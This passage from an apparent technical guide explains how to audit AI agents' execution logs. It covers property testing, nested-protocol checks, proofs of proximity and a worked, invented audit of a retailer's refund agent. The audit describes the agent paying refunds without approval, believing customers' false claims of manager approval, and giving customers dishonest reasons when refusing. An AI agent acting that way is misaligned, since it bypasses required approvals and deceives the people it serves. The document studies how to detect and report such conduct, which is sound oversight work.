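| all twelve lengths | 4,753 | 67,625 |

An auditor should therefore read any trace shorter than about 68,000 events in full. The number of reads rises quickly as the deviations to be detected get smaller. With the same automaton and ε = 1%, the test takes about 785,000 reads, more than a third of the retailer's trace.

These figures are upper limits from a proof that covers every strongly connected automaton, and a method designed for one rule can need far fewer reads. Rule D's automaton has two states, not counting the failed one, so the general algorithm needs up to 338,000 reads at ε = 1%, while the simple method needs 110. An auditor who wants to use property testing should look for a simpler method that suits the rule before turning to the general algorithm.

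### Trivial, easy and hard rules

The original tester by Alon and colleagues needed a number of reads proportional to log³(1/ε)/ε. Bathie and colleagues reduced this to log(1/ε)/ε and proved that regular languages fall into exactly three classes.

| Class | Reads needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trivial | none, once the trace is long enough | the whole trace contains an even number of toggles |
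| easy | proportional to 1/ε | calls and results alternate |
| hard | proportional to log(1/ε)/ε | every session contains an even number of toggles |

Testing can require much less reading than checking. To check whether a trace contains an even number of toggles, a checker has to read all of it, because any unread event might be another toggle. But changing one event is always enough to make an odd number even, so no long trace is ε-far from satisfying this rule. A tester can therefore accept every long trace without reading any of it and still meet the definition of a tester.

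For strongly connected automata, the class depends on the number of *minimal* blocking factors, those that contain no shorter blocking factor. The toggle count for the whole trace has none, because any stretch can be part of a trace with an even total. Rule D has two if the tester tracks positions: a call in an even position and a result in an odd one. The filter rule has infinitely many, because a session with an odd number of toggles can be any length and no shorter part of it has to be a violation.

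The last example is hard because the tester has to read every part of a session. In the proof, most of the trace is harmless, but some regions consist of many copies of a single faulty session, whose length varies at random from region to region. Unless the tester makes enough reads in a region, some place inside the session goes unread in every copy. One more toggle at that place would make every copy valid, so the tester has to accept. The locations of the long sessions aren't known in advance, so the tester has to make reads for every possible length, which explains the logarithm.

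Some rules have automata that are not strongly connected. Suppose the agent may not email anybody outside the company after opening a private file. Once the agent has opened one, the automaton can never return to the state in which outside emails are allowed. The evidence of a violation is then a *blocking sequence*, in this case the opening of a private file followed by an outside email, possibly a million positions later in the trace.

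This rule is easy to test by sampling. If a trace is ε-far from satisfying it, some point in the trace has at least εn/2 openings of private files up to it and at least εn/2 outside emails after it. Otherwise, removing the openings before some point and the emails after it would repair the trace in fewer than εn changes. At ε = 1%, the probability that k random reads miss at least one of the two groups is at most 2 × 0.995ᵏ, which falls below 1/3 at 358 reads.

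### Two restrictions on the three classes

Bathie and colleagues proved the classification only for *non-adaptive* testers, which choose all their positions before reading any of them. Their 2025 conference version lacked this restriction, and the full version adds it because the result is false without it.

They show this with a language identical to the filter rule. An adaptive tester picks a random event. If the event opens or closes a session, the tester reads on until the next opening or closing, and rejects if the stretch it has read is a blocking factor. Otherwise, it picks another random event. The gaps between openings and closings add up to at most the length of the trace, so each attempt takes at most two reads on average. The tester stops after 324/ε reads in total, or 3,240 at ε = 10%, compared with 67,625 for the general algorithm.

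An auditor can nearly always choose where to read next based on what they have just read, so a "hard" rule doesn't necessarily take many reads to audit. The number of reads adaptive testers need for regular languages in general is still an open question.

The classification also covers only testers with *one-sided error*, which never reject a conforming trace. Auditors want this property because every rejection then includes a stretch of the log that proves the violation. But the guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, and even at a low error rate, labelling errors add up over a few hundred reads, as they do over a complete trace. A person should therefore verify each reported violation before the auditor rejects the trace.

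### Rules that one change can repair

For many of the rules that matter most to a retailer, being ε-far is the wrong thing to test. Rule A forbids a refund without an earlier approval. For one order, replacing the first event with an approval makes any trace satisfy the rule, so the distance from conforming is never more than 1. With ε = 1%, no trace of more than 100 events is ε-far, so a valid tester can accept all such traces without reading anything, including one in which the agent refunded the same order 10,000 times without approval.

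| Rule | Changes that repair a trace | Can a long trace be 1%-far? |
|---|---|---|
| A, for one order | at most one | no |
| B, for one case | at most one (make the last event close the case) | no |
| C | one for each dishonest refusal | only if at least 1% of all events are dishonest refusals |
| D | one for each event in the wrong position | yes |

The mathematics is sound, but the distance measures how much of the record would have to change for it to conform, which has little to do with harm. Under the rule about private files, an agent that opens one file and then sends 10,000 emails to outsiders is only one change away from conforming. An agent that opens private files and emails outsiders throughout its run is much further away, though it may have leaked less.

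Under Rule C, a trace in which refusals make up 0.5% of the events can't be 1%-far, even if every refusal is a lie. Sampling only from the refusals avoids this problem.

Random reads also work poorly for checking a prohibition on a single act, such as refunding a gift card, because they will probably miss something that happens once in two million events. Giving gift-card refunds a higher weight in the distance doesn't solve this, because the tester would then have to read the heavily weighted events more often. That requires knowing where they are, and an auditor who knows that can read them directly.

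Most of these difficulties disappear if the auditor can divide the long trace into cases. If the log has an index of order numbers, the auditor can pick refunded orders at random and look up each order's few events. If 299 sampled orders all had approval, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the refunded orders lacked it. This is ordinary sampling of short traces, and for Rule A the auditor learns something more useful from it than from any property tester.

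### When the log loses an event

The Hamming distance compares events position by position, so one missing record can greatly increase it. Suppose a trace of one million events alternates perfectly between calls and results, but the logging server loses one result halfway through. Every later event shifts by one position, which leaves about half of the trace's events in the wrong position. The 110-read test for Rule D is then practically certain to reject the trace.

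The rejection is correct in a narrow sense, because the trace contains two calls in a row. But an auditor could easily take it to mean that the agent broke the rule thousands of times, when the only fault is one lost record.

The *edit distance* also allows insertions and deletions, like the alignments that process analysts use. By this measure, the trace is one insertion away from conforming. To test Rule D under this distance, the auditor can read random pairs of neighbouring events and look for two calls or two results in a row. Inserting one event into each such pair repairs the trace, apart from a possible extra call at the beginning. So if a trace of this length is 1%-far in edit distance, nearly 1% of its neighbouring pairs must be faulty. By reading about 110 pairs, or 220 events, the auditor finds a faulty pair with a probability of 2/3.

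This version no longer depends on whether a position is odd or even, so the auditor can use it on a raw log by skipping the messages between one call or result and the next. It will almost certainly accept the trace with the lost record, since only one pair out of a million is faulty.

| | Trace with one lost record | Trace with 1% of its pairs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 110 single events (Hamming distance) | almost always rejects | depends on where the faults are |
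| 110 neighbouring pairs (edit distance) | almost always accepts | rejects about two times in three |

The top-right entry may be surprising. If the faulty pairs come in twos, and the second quickly cancels the shift caused by the first, few positions are wrong and the single-event test can miss them. If they are further apart, long stretches of the trace are shifted and the test will detect them.

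The edit distance between two traces is never larger than their Hamming distance, so any trace that is ε-far in edit distance is also ε-far in Hamming distance. Bathie and colleagues point out that their testers remain valid for both. The lower limits on the number of reads do not carry over in the same way. They expect the same three classes to hold for the edit distance but have not proved it.

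Logs can also have whole blocks in the wrong place, for example if somebody merges the records of two servers and puts Tuesday before Monday. Even the edit distance is then large, because every event in the block has to be deleted and inserted again. *Approximate Satisfiability and Equivalence* (Fischer, Magniez and de Rougemont, 2010) uses an *edit distance with moves*, which also lets a block move to another position. An auditor should choose the distance before seeing the result, according to which faults in the log are harmless.

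### Finding data races from a fixed number of events

In *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (2023), Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues applied property testing to real execution traces to look for data races, a common bug in programs that run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program forces one access to come before the other. Suppose two threads each add an €80 refund to the day's total. Both read the old total of €500 and both write back €580, so one refund is lost. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait until the other has finished.

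Existing detectors check every event, which slows a program down so much that companies use them mainly for in-house testing. The new detector, RPT, checks only randomly chosen windows of the trace. This works because whether two accesses race depends only on those accesses and the events between them, so if a window contains a race, the whole trace does too. The same reasoning fails for Rule A, because a window may show a refund without an approval when the approval came before the window began.

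The rest of the argument resembles the one for regular languages. Two race-free stretches can always be joined by a short series of lock operations that forces everything in the first to happen before everything in the second. This takes at most m = 4t + 2h events, where t is the number of threads and h is the largest number of locks held at any moment. A trace that is far from race-free must therefore contain many separate races, many of them within short stretches. To detect an ε-far trace with a probability of at least 1 − δ, RPT checks

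15·ln(1/δ)/(2ε) windows of 4m/ε events each.

The experiments used ε = 1% and δ = 10%. For a program with m = 70, this gives 1,727 windows of 28,000 events, or about 48 million events, whatever the trace's length. The average trace in the experiments had 297 million events, so RPT would check about a sixth of a trace of that length. For the longest, with 2.8 billion events, the share would be under 2%.

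Al Thokair and colleagues ran RPT 50 times on each of 149 traces from 90 programs. On the longer traces, RPT was faster than FastTrack, which checks every event, and Pacer, an earlier detector that also uses sampling. For most groups of traces, RPT was about as likely as Pacer, or more likely, to find at least one race.

RPT also did much better than the theory guarantees. It detected races with high probability even in traces with only about one race warning per ten million events, which are nowhere near 1%-far. The size of the sample probably explains much of this. At that rate, a sample of 48 million events contains about five warnings on average, and RPT needs to detect only one. In 29 traces, fewer than 5% of the races were between events close enough to fit into one window, yet RPT found a race in 84% of runs on average. It never found one in the one trace with no close races.

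These results are encouraging, but the programs came mainly from earlier studies of race detectors, and almost all of them had races. The results show that RPT is good at finding a race when there are many, but not that it would find a rare one. RPT also reduces only the work of analysing events, not of recording them, and the researchers had already recorded the complete traces.

Their advice on choosing ε is also useful to auditors. Because nobody knows in advance how far a trace is from conforming, they suggest starting with a large ε and lowering it step by step for as long as time and money allow. An auditor can start investigating once a violation turns up. Until then, each step rules out smaller deviations than the one before. When they lowered ε from 0.5 to 0.001 on one program, the running time and the chance of finding a race both rose.

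### When a partial reading is worthwhile

Reading only part of a trace saves money only if interpreting each event is expensive. Suppose the retailer's agent rewrites two million product descriptions in one run, and each must agree with the supplier's data sheet. If a person needs two minutes to check each description, checking all of them would take about 67,000 hours, while checking 299 would take about ten.

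The trace must also contain many more events than the auditor reads. This is easy when the auditor reads a few hundred single events, but harder with the general algorithm. At ε = 1% and three states, a trace of two million events saves the auditor only about 60% of the work, and three runs for higher confidence would take more work than reading everything. The auditor must be able to fetch any event directly, too. If the log is a compressed file that a program can read only from the beginning, skipping most of it may save little time.

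Finally, the faults have to be numerous, but they don't have to be spread evenly. If the agent worked correctly for three weeks and then stopped consulting the data sheets, random reads would find the faults in the last week as easily as the same number scattered over the month. Property testing is therefore better suited to persistent problems, such as an agent that regularly skips a step or gets worse during a long run, than to isolated incidents.

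The auditor doesn't need a theorem about regular languages to check the product descriptions, because each can be judged separately and ordinary random sampling gives the same answer. The theory is useful when the rule concerns the sequence of events, the evidence fits into short windows, and the trace has no natural division into cases. The filter rule would meet these conditions if a language model had to work out from the agent's messages whether the agent had toggled the filter. Few business rules meet them, because most concern a particular order, customer or payment that the auditor can look up.

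How well partial reading works on the traces of AI agents also depends on how faults are distributed in them. The application to execution traces that Bathie and colleagues mention is race detection in ordinary software, where success depended on races that recurred many times within short stretches. An agent that repeats one mistake in a loop for hours would produce a similar pattern, but an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong person would not. An auditor could find out which pattern is more common by labelling every fault in a few long agent traces and then measuring how often a partial reading finds those faults.

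## Testing protocols with nested steps

The theorem that a fixed number of reads is enough applies to regular languages, but rules about nesting are usually not regular. Helper jobs can be nested, and so can database transactions (groups of changes that take effect either together or not at all) and lists in a JSON document. In each case, whatever starts last must end first.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has two kinds of sub-task. We write ( and ) for the start and end of a helper's job, and [ and ] for the start and end of a payment transaction.

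- In the trace **( [ ] )** the helper opens a transaction, closes it and finishes.
- In the trace **( [ ) ]** the helper finishes while its transaction is still open.

A checker that only counts open jobs and open transactions would pass both traces. To catch the error, it has to record the order in which the open sub-tasks started. It can do this with a stack, adding each start to the top and comparing each end with the top entry. A finite automaton can't do this at unlimited depth, and even with a depth limit it needs a separate state for every possible stack. With two kinds of sub-task, there are more than a million possible stacks of height 20.

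If a program can recognise the events, an auditor should run a stack over the whole trace. Reading only part of it is worth considering if a program can't recognise them, for example because a language model has to work out from messages when a helper finished.

### Why short windows miss the fault

Alon and colleagues proved that no constant number of reads is enough once there are two kinds of bracket. In their construction for a trace of one million events, the agent starts k helper jobs and ends them all, where k is a random number between 125,000 and 250,000. It then starts at least 250,000 sub-tasks, each inside the one before and each of a random kind, and ends them. The ends mirror the starts in a conforming trace, but in a faulty one they are of random kinds, so about half are wrong.

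Nearly every short window contains only starts or only ends, and such a window could come from either trace. To distinguish the traces, the auditor has to read the start and the end of the same sub-task, which may be hundreds of thousands of events apart, at positions that depend on k. Any two positions are a matching start and end for at most one value of k. If an auditor picks 100 positions in advance, they form 4,950 pairs, and the chance that any pair matches is at most 4%.

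An auditor who can choose each position after seeing the previous event can find k here by binary search in only about 17 reads. Harder examples therefore scatter sub-tasks that end immediately among the long ones. To find the partner of an event, the auditor then has to know how many sub-tasks in between ended immediately. If each did so with probability 1/2, that number would be fairly predictable. Jackman and colleagues prevent this by making the probability itself random, so that any two relevant positions match with probability only about 3/n. Since q reads give at most q² pairs, an auditor who fixes the positions in advance needs on the order of √n reads.

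### The published bounds

When there is only one kind of sub-task, the number of positions the tester reads does not depend on the trace's length. The tester treats the trace as a walk that goes up when a sub-task starts and down when one ends. A conforming walk never drops below zero and finishes at zero. The tester reads random positions and estimates how far the walk departs from these conditions.

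For example, if 20,000 helper jobs in a trace of one million events never end, 10,000 changes would repair the trace, so it is 1%-far. A random sample of 10,000 events would contain about 200 more starts than ends, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 100. Jackman and colleagues proved that the required number of reads is proportional to 1/ε², even if a single event can start several jobs at once.

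In 2003, Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld published the first detailed bounds for testing Dyck languages (sets of correctly nested bracket sequences) with two or more kinds of bracket. Fischer, Magniez and Starikovskaya narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds in *Improved bounds for testing Dyck languages* (2017). Jackman and colleagues nearly closed it in September 2026, and Strauss independently did the same in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Testing Residual-String Equality and Parenthesis Languages* (2026). In the table, n is the length of the trace and δ can be any small positive number, here 0.05.

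| Result for two or more kinds | Growth term | Value for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| every tester needs at least (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld) | n^(1/11) | 4 |
| every tester needs at least (Fischer and colleagues) | n^(1/5) | 16 |
| every tester needs at least (Jackman and colleagues; Strauss) | n^(2/5) | 251 |
| the same, with positions fixed in advance | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| a tester exists with (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld) | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
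| a tester exists with (Fischer and colleagues) | n^(2/5+δ) | 501 |
| the same, with positions fixed in advance (Strauss) | n^(1/2+δ) | 1,995 |

The tester by Fischer and colleagues cuts the trace into blocks and checks some of them internally. It also estimates how many starts and ends in each block have partners in other blocks, identifies which blocks probably contain each other's partners, and compares samples from them.

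The values in the table leave out constant factors and the dependence on ε, so they are not the actual numbers of reads. For the tester by Parnas and colleagues, the value must also be multiplied by 1/ε³. At ε = 10% the result is 10 million, ten times the length of the trace. For the tester by Fischer and colleagues, the exponent of 1/ε grows rapidly as δ shrinks. Strauss reduced this exponent, but even an exponent of 4 would multiply 501 by 10,000. The theorems describe how the number of reads grows as traces get longer, and the testers probably save no reads at a million events.

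These testers also sometimes reject a conforming trace. Alon and colleagues showed that avoiding this requires reading a number of events proportional to n, even with one kind of bracket. Suppose a trace has 510,000 starts followed by 490,000 ends. Unless the auditor reads more than 490,000 of the starts, the unread events could include enough ends to balance the trace. A rejection based on a smaller sample is therefore statistical evidence of a violation, and the events in the sample do not prove it.

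The edit distance with moves counts moving a whole block as one change. Under this distance, every context-free language has a tester that makes a constant number of reads. But a trace with 500,000 step ends followed by 500,000 step starts can be a single move away from conforming, and few auditors would accept treating it as close to correct.

### Limiting the depth

If the retailer forbids nesting beyond a fixed depth, the rule becomes regular. The general algorithm by Bathie and colleagues then applies, but the number of states roughly doubles with each level, and the number of reads grows with its square. Their published constants give these figures for two kinds of sub-task at ε = 10%:

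| Greatest depth allowed | States | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 68,000 |
| 2 | 7 | 406,000 |
| 3 | 15 | 2,060,000 |

At depth 3, the auditor would do better to read the whole trace of a million events. A method designed for this rule might need far fewer reads, as with the filter rule. A depth limit is more useful for complete checks, because the auditor can then use any tool that works with finite automata. The limit also changes the policy, since an agent that delegates correctly but one level too deep breaks the rule.

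### Reading everything once with little memory

A streaming algorithm reads the whole trace in order but stores only a little of it. A single counter is enough when there is one kind of sub-task, but with several kinds, an exact checker may need to remember every open sub-task. François, Magniez and colleagues (2015), in *Streaming Property Testing of Visibly Pushdown Languages*, reduce the memory needed by promising, as other property testers do, to catch only traces that are far from conforming.

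Their method covers visibly pushdown languages, in which the type of each event alone determines whether the checker adds to the pile, removes from it or leaves it alone. These languages can express more than matching brackets. For instance, a rule could require a helper to hand back the same permissions it had at the start. The algorithm replaces completed stretches with short summaries based on samples. It never rejects a conforming trace, and the memory it needs is proportional to

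m⁵ · 2^(3m²) · (log n)⁶ · log(1/η) / ε⁴

where m is the number of states and η is the accepted probability of missing a trace that is ε-far. The distance here is an edit distance in which a start can only be inserted or deleted together with its end.

The memory grows slowly with n, but the other factors are large. For one state, a million events and ε = 10%, the expression comes to several trillion. An ordinary stack for the same trace never holds more than a million entries, which fit easily into a laptop's memory, so the stack is the better choice. Neither method reduces the work of recognising events, because both read all of them.

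### Recording each event's depth and partner

The logging software can save the auditor the search for partners by recording where each sub-task starts and ends. For the trace ( [ ] ), the log might look like this:

| Record | Event | Depth | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | ] | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | ) | 1 | 1 |

When a sub-task starts, the software can't yet record the number of the matching end event, so it has to add that number to a separate index after the sub-task ends. The extra storage is two numbers per event.

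If the auditor can trust the annotations, the number of events to read doesn't depend on the length of the trace. The auditor picks 299 sub-tasks at random and reads both ends of each, 598 events in total. If the kinds match in every pair, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are mismatched. The index also helps the auditor check rules about content, such as a rule that a helper's final report must answer the question it received.

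If the audited system wrote the annotations, the auditor has to verify three conditions:

1. The trace begins with a start and finishes with an end, both at depth 1. In between, a start right after a start is one level deeper, an end right after an end is one level shallower, and otherwise the depth stays the same.
2. Every end names an earlier start of the same kind and depth.
3. Every start has exactly one end that names it.

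A trace that meets all three conditions throughout is correctly nested. At any given depth, starts and ends must alternate, so each end has only one unused earlier start to refer to.

Checking the conditions at random places does not give the same assurance. Suppose the agent starts a group of 250,000 sub-tasks of random kinds, then starts another 250,000 inside them. It then ends the whole outer group before the inner one, ending the sub-tasks within each group in reverse order. This is the error in ( [ ) ], with 250,000 sub-tasks in place of each pair of brackets. If the system numbers the depths in each group from 1 to 250,000, the second and third conditions hold everywhere. The depth condition fails at only two places, where the starts switch from the outer group to the inner one and where the ends do the same. A sample of a few hundred events would almost certainly miss both.

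The auditor should therefore recompute the depths over the whole trace if a program can recognise the starts and ends. If recognising them takes judgement, the auditor also has to compare a random sample of the recorded kinds with the original messages. Because the system may have left out a sub-task, the auditor also needs an outside record, such as the payment database's list of transactions.

### Proofs that the auditor can check with few reads

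The system's operator can instead supply a short proof that the trace conforms, and the auditor doesn't have to trust it. *Proofs of Proximity for Context-Free Languages and Read-Once Branching Programs* (Goldreich, Gur and Rothblum, 2016) showed that such proofs exist for every context-free language. They are most useful for grammars other than simple brackets, because nobody knows a general tester for those grammars that reads only a small part of the trace.

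For brackets, the proof is a division of the trace into regions, each of which should be correctly nested on its own. A region may have gaps, as long as other whole regions fill them. For instance, if a trace consists of 500,000 starts followed by 500,000 ends, one region could contain the first 500 events and the last 500. The start and end of a sub-task then lie in the same region, however far apart they are in the trace.

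The auditor first checks, without reading the trace, that the regions cover every event exactly once, nest properly and have even lengths. The auditor then picks regions at random, with probability proportional to their length, and checks each with a stack. If the trace is 10%-far, on average at least 10% of a region's events need changing, no matter how the operator drew the regions. Each random region is therefore faulty with probability at least 10%, so 11 regions are enough to find a faulty one with probability 2/3, or 110 if the trace is 1%-far.

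| Regions in a trace of one million events | Events in each | Reads at ε = 10% | Reads at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The proof must give two positions for each region, so 10,000 regions take about 50 kilobytes. Conforming traces with a correct proof always pass, and a failed region shows exactly where the proof fails. The operator may have drawn the regions incorrectly, so the auditor should ask for a corrected proof before concluding that the agent broke the rule.

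Goldreich and colleagues also describe a version for brackets that combines a proof with the tester by Parnas and colleagues. The number of reads it needs grows more slowly with n than the simple version's, but the factor of 1/ε³ makes it worse for a trace of this size.

An interactive version further reduces how much the auditor has to read. The auditor picks a region, the operator divides it into smaller regions, and they repeat this until almost nothing is left to read. With six rounds and ten regions per round, the growth term is 10 for reads at ε = 10% and about 12,000 for the messages they exchange.

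Both versions move work from the auditor to the operator, who must label every event to draw the regions. The auditor still has to make sure the operator cannot change the log after learning which regions the auditor will read, for example by having an outside party hold a fingerprint of the log beforehand. The auditor must also choose the regions only after receiving the proof, read the events from the original log, and label them independently. The proof covers only events in the log, so the comparison with the payment database is still necessary.

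## Carrying out and reporting a complete audit

Suppose the retailer asks an outside auditor whether its refund agent followed Rules A, C and D from April to June 2026. The log contains 40,000 traces, one for each case. All figures about the retailer in this section are invented.

### Before the first check

The auditor first decides what claim each result must support. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that this choice sets the burden of proof. If every violation matters, as with unapproved refunds, the check must miss as few as possible, and people can dismiss the false alarms. If the auditor wants a rate, such as the share of refusals that are dishonest, missed violations and false alarms both distort it.

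The auditor then looks for incomplete records. Of the 40,000 traces, 39,400 ended normally, 480 crashed, and 120 were cut short because the recording stopped. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) drop incomplete runs from their worked example, which tests how well models solve security puzzles. They add that the right choice depends on the purpose. The auditor keeps all 40,000 traces because dropping the incomplete ones could remove violations from a conformance audit, since an agent may well crash just after paying the wrong customer.

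The bank's list of outgoing payments shows 45 refunds that are missing from the log. All 45 belong to traces that break off, and the approval service's database has an approval that predates each refund. The report will list them separately because the auditor couldn't check them using the log.

### Rule A on every trace

The machine for Rule A runs on all 40,000 traces and flags 312 refunds. A person reviews each flag, which takes about ten minutes, or 52 hours in total. The reviewer asks three questions in a fixed order:

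1. Did the event happen as the label describes it? If not, the flag is a labelling error.
2. Did an approval exist that the log lacks? If another record shows one, the flag comes from a logging gap.
3. Does the written policy forbid what the agent did? If not, the formula is wrong.

If the flag survives all three, it is a real violation.

| What the reviewer found | Flags | Settled as | What changes |
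|---|---|---|---|
| the agent paid before the approval arrived (70), or believed a customer who said a manager had approved (14) | 84 | real violation | the retailer corrects the agent |
| the agent used the refund tool's preview option, so no money moved | 61 | labelling error | the parser reads the preview option |
| approvals from two hours on 14 May never reached the log, but the approval service has them | 119 | logging gap | the auditor adds the missing approvals, and the retailer sets an alarm for skipped record numbers |
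| the service itself was down, and staff say they approved by phone | 8 | undecided | the retailer starts recording phone approvals |
| the order cost less than €10, and the policy exempts such orders | 40 | badly written rule | the formula gains the exemption |

To overturn a flag, the reviewer needs evidence such as an entry in the approval service's database. Presuming that someone approved the action is not enough, so eight flags remain undecided. Each settled flag becomes a test trace for the next version of the rule.

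So far, every correction has lowered the number of violations, because people have reviewed only flags. To find violations that the checker missed, the auditor also lists every tool name in the log and asks what each tool does. One tool, added in May, issues vouchers. The policy's owner decides that vouchers count as refunds, and version 2 of the rule includes them.

Version 2 runs on the whole log again and raises 103 flags. These are the 84 real violations, the eight undecided refunds and 11 vouchers that the agent issued without approval. The final count is 95 violations among 18,600 refunds and vouchers that needed approval, or 0.51%. If all eight undecided refunds were violations too, the rate would be 0.55%.

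Reading a sample of unflagged refunds would add little. If 299 of them were all fine, the auditor could rule out a missed rate of 1%, but 1% of 18,600 refunds would be 186 missed violations, nearly twice the number found. A better test is to match the bank's whole payment list against the approval service's database. This test uses neither the log nor the parser, and here it finds no further violations. It can't find missing vouchers, because those never pass through the bank.

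Kirgis and colleagues similarly sorted failures by cause when they examined the airline tasks in τ-Bench, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

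The faults were real, and people checked each one by hand, but the increase in the average is hard to interpret. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. A search for tasks that agents passed by mistake might have lowered it again.

### Rule D on every trace

Rule D requires tool calls and results to alternate. The traces average 30 events, so the log has about 1.2 million events, and a program can check them all in seconds. Reading only part of each trace would gain nothing, because the simple tester for this rule makes 110 reads per trace, more than most of these traces contain, and could still miss a single fault.

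The machine flags 2,150 traces. Reading them all would take weeks, so the auditor groups them by the pair of events that broke the pattern and reads some from each group.

- In 1,980 traces, the agent looked up the order and the delivery status at the same time. The policy's owner considers this harmless, so the rule was too strict. Version 2 only forbids a call that moves money while another call is waiting for its result.
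- In 100 traces, the logging server reconnected and wrote the same result twice. The auditor removes the duplicates, and the retailer repairs the server.
- In 70 traces, the agent called the refund tool while the approval request was still open. These are the same 70 early payments that broke Rule A, so the report lists them under both rules but counts them as 70 incidents, not 140.

### Rule C on a sample

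The log records 6,000 cases as refused. The auditor draws 2,000 of these at random and has a language model judge whether each refusal gave the customer the real reason. The auditor wrote and tested the model's prompt using refusals from March, then left it unchanged.

The model flags 180 of the 2,000 refusals. Two people then read all 180, along with 400 chosen at random from the other 1,820. They receive the 580 refusals in random order and don't know which ones the model flagged, as Dubois and colleagues recommend.

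| Model's verdict | Refusals | Read by people | Dishonest | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 180 | 180 | 108 | 108 |
| not flagged | 1,820 | 400 | 4 | 18 |

The model's own rate was 9%. The corrected rate is 126 out of 2,000, or 6.3%, with a 95% interval from about 4.9% to 7.7%. For the whole log, that means roughly 300 to 460 dishonest refusals. To reach the same precision without the model, people would have had to read about 1,200 refusals instead of 580.

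The same reading validates the model. The model caught an estimated 86% of the dishonest refusals and passed 96% of the honest ones. The 86% is uncertain because it depends on the four dishonest refusals the model missed, and plausible values range from 70% to 94%. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed violations to measure sensitivity, but had trouble finding that many even after oversampling flagged traces.

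The retailer also switched its agent to a new model on 1 June, and the share of refusals that the labeller flagged rose from 7% to 13%.

| | April and May | June |
|---|---|---|
| refusals in the sample | 1,333 | 667 |
| flagged by the labeller | 93 (7.0%) | 87 (13.0%) |
| flagged, and dishonest according to people | 71 (5.3%) | 37 (5.5%) |

The agent was almost as honest after the update as before, at least among the refusals that the labeller flagged. The new model writes longer refusals, which the labeller misclassifies more often. The labeller passed about 98% of honest refusals before the update and 92% afterwards. Without the human reading, the retailer would probably have blamed the new model.

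### Symptoms and likely causes

Unexpected results often come from the rule, the labeller or the log, and the pattern of flags usually suggests where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| no violations at all | the rule's condition never arose; a tool's name changed, so the parser no longer finds it; the agent's software already blocks whatever this rule forbids | count how often the condition arose, then insert a violation and see whether the checker flags it |
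| flags concentrated on one tool | its approvals don't reach the log; the policy exempts it; the agent misuses it | compare ten flags with the tool's own records |
| flags concentrated in a few hours | an outage or a faulty software release | look for skipped record numbers |
| a rate that jumps after a model update | the agent changed; the labeller misreads the new agent; the labeller itself changed; the agent now gets different cases | have people read cases from before and after, and run the old and new labellers on the same traces |
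| reviewers overturn most flags | the rule is too strict; the labeller lacks context; real violations are very rare | sort the overturned flags by reason |

A jump in the compliance rate is informative only if it exceeds the usual variation. In the deception test by Fogliato and colleagues, five repeated judgements of the same 120 conversations gave compliance rates between 81% and 83%. Changing only how much evidence the judge needed to report a violation raised the rate from about 80% to above 90%. A company that rewords its labeller's instructions in the same week as it updates its agent will have trouble explaining a ten-point change.

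Reviewers can overturn most flags even when experts wrote the rules. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good are the Specs?*, tested existing formal rules for Java by monitoring software while its tests ran. The journal version, *How effective are existing Java API specifications for finding bugs*, reports that 82.81% of the 652 violations they inspected for hand-written rules were false alarms, as were 97.89% of the 200 they inspected for automatically derived rules. The work was still useful, because the team reported 95 bugs and developers had fixed or accepted 76 of them.

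Rare violations have the same effect. When Mohl and colleagues tested the GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools, only 16% of its flags were correct, mainly because few traces had the flaw. The scanner also often flagged broken tools on CORE-Bench, which deliberately leaves out software packages so that the agent has to install them.

### What the report must contain

Another auditor with access to the log should be able to repeat the work and get the same numbers. That requires at least the following:

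| Item | Entry in the retailer's report (invented) |
|---|---|
| rule versions | wording, formula and date of each version; Rule A raised 312 flags in version 1 and 103 in version 2 |
| population and dates | all 40,000 cases from 1 April to 30 June 2026; new agent model from 1 June |
| missing data | 120 traces break off; 45 refunds known only from the bank; two hours of approvals restored from another database |
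| labeller | model and prompt; sensitivity 86% (70% to 94%); specificity 98% before 1 June and 92% after |
| sampling method | 2,000 of 6,000 refusals at random; people read all 180 flagged and 400 of the others |
| results and intervals | Rule A: 95 violations and 8 undecided among 18,600; Rule C: 6.3% (4.9% to 7.7%); Rule D: 70 violations, all of which also break Rule A |
| not examined | Rule B; vouchers missing from the log; refusals that the log doesn't record as refusals; whether each approval was justified |

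The report should include the results of version 1 even though the auditor replaced it. Without them, readers could not tell whether the auditor corrected a mistake or kept changing the rule until the number looked better. Version 2 was fitted to this log, so its first independent test will be on the next quarter's traces.

For Rule A, the auditors could justifiably write, "Of the 18,600 logged refunds and vouchers that needed approval between April and June 2026, 95 had no earlier approval, and we could not decide 8." Writing "The agent obtains approval for 99.5% of refunds" would overstate the result, because it turns a count from one quarter into a claim about how the agent behaves in general, including after future updates. It also leaves out the undecided cases and the fact that "refund" now includes vouchers.

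For Rule C, the auditor should write that an estimated 6.3% of the log's refusals were dishonest and give the interval. The statement "we found 108 dishonest refusals" is true but misleading, because the 108 come from a third of the refusals and leave out those the labeller missed.

### How METR investigated OpenAI's agents

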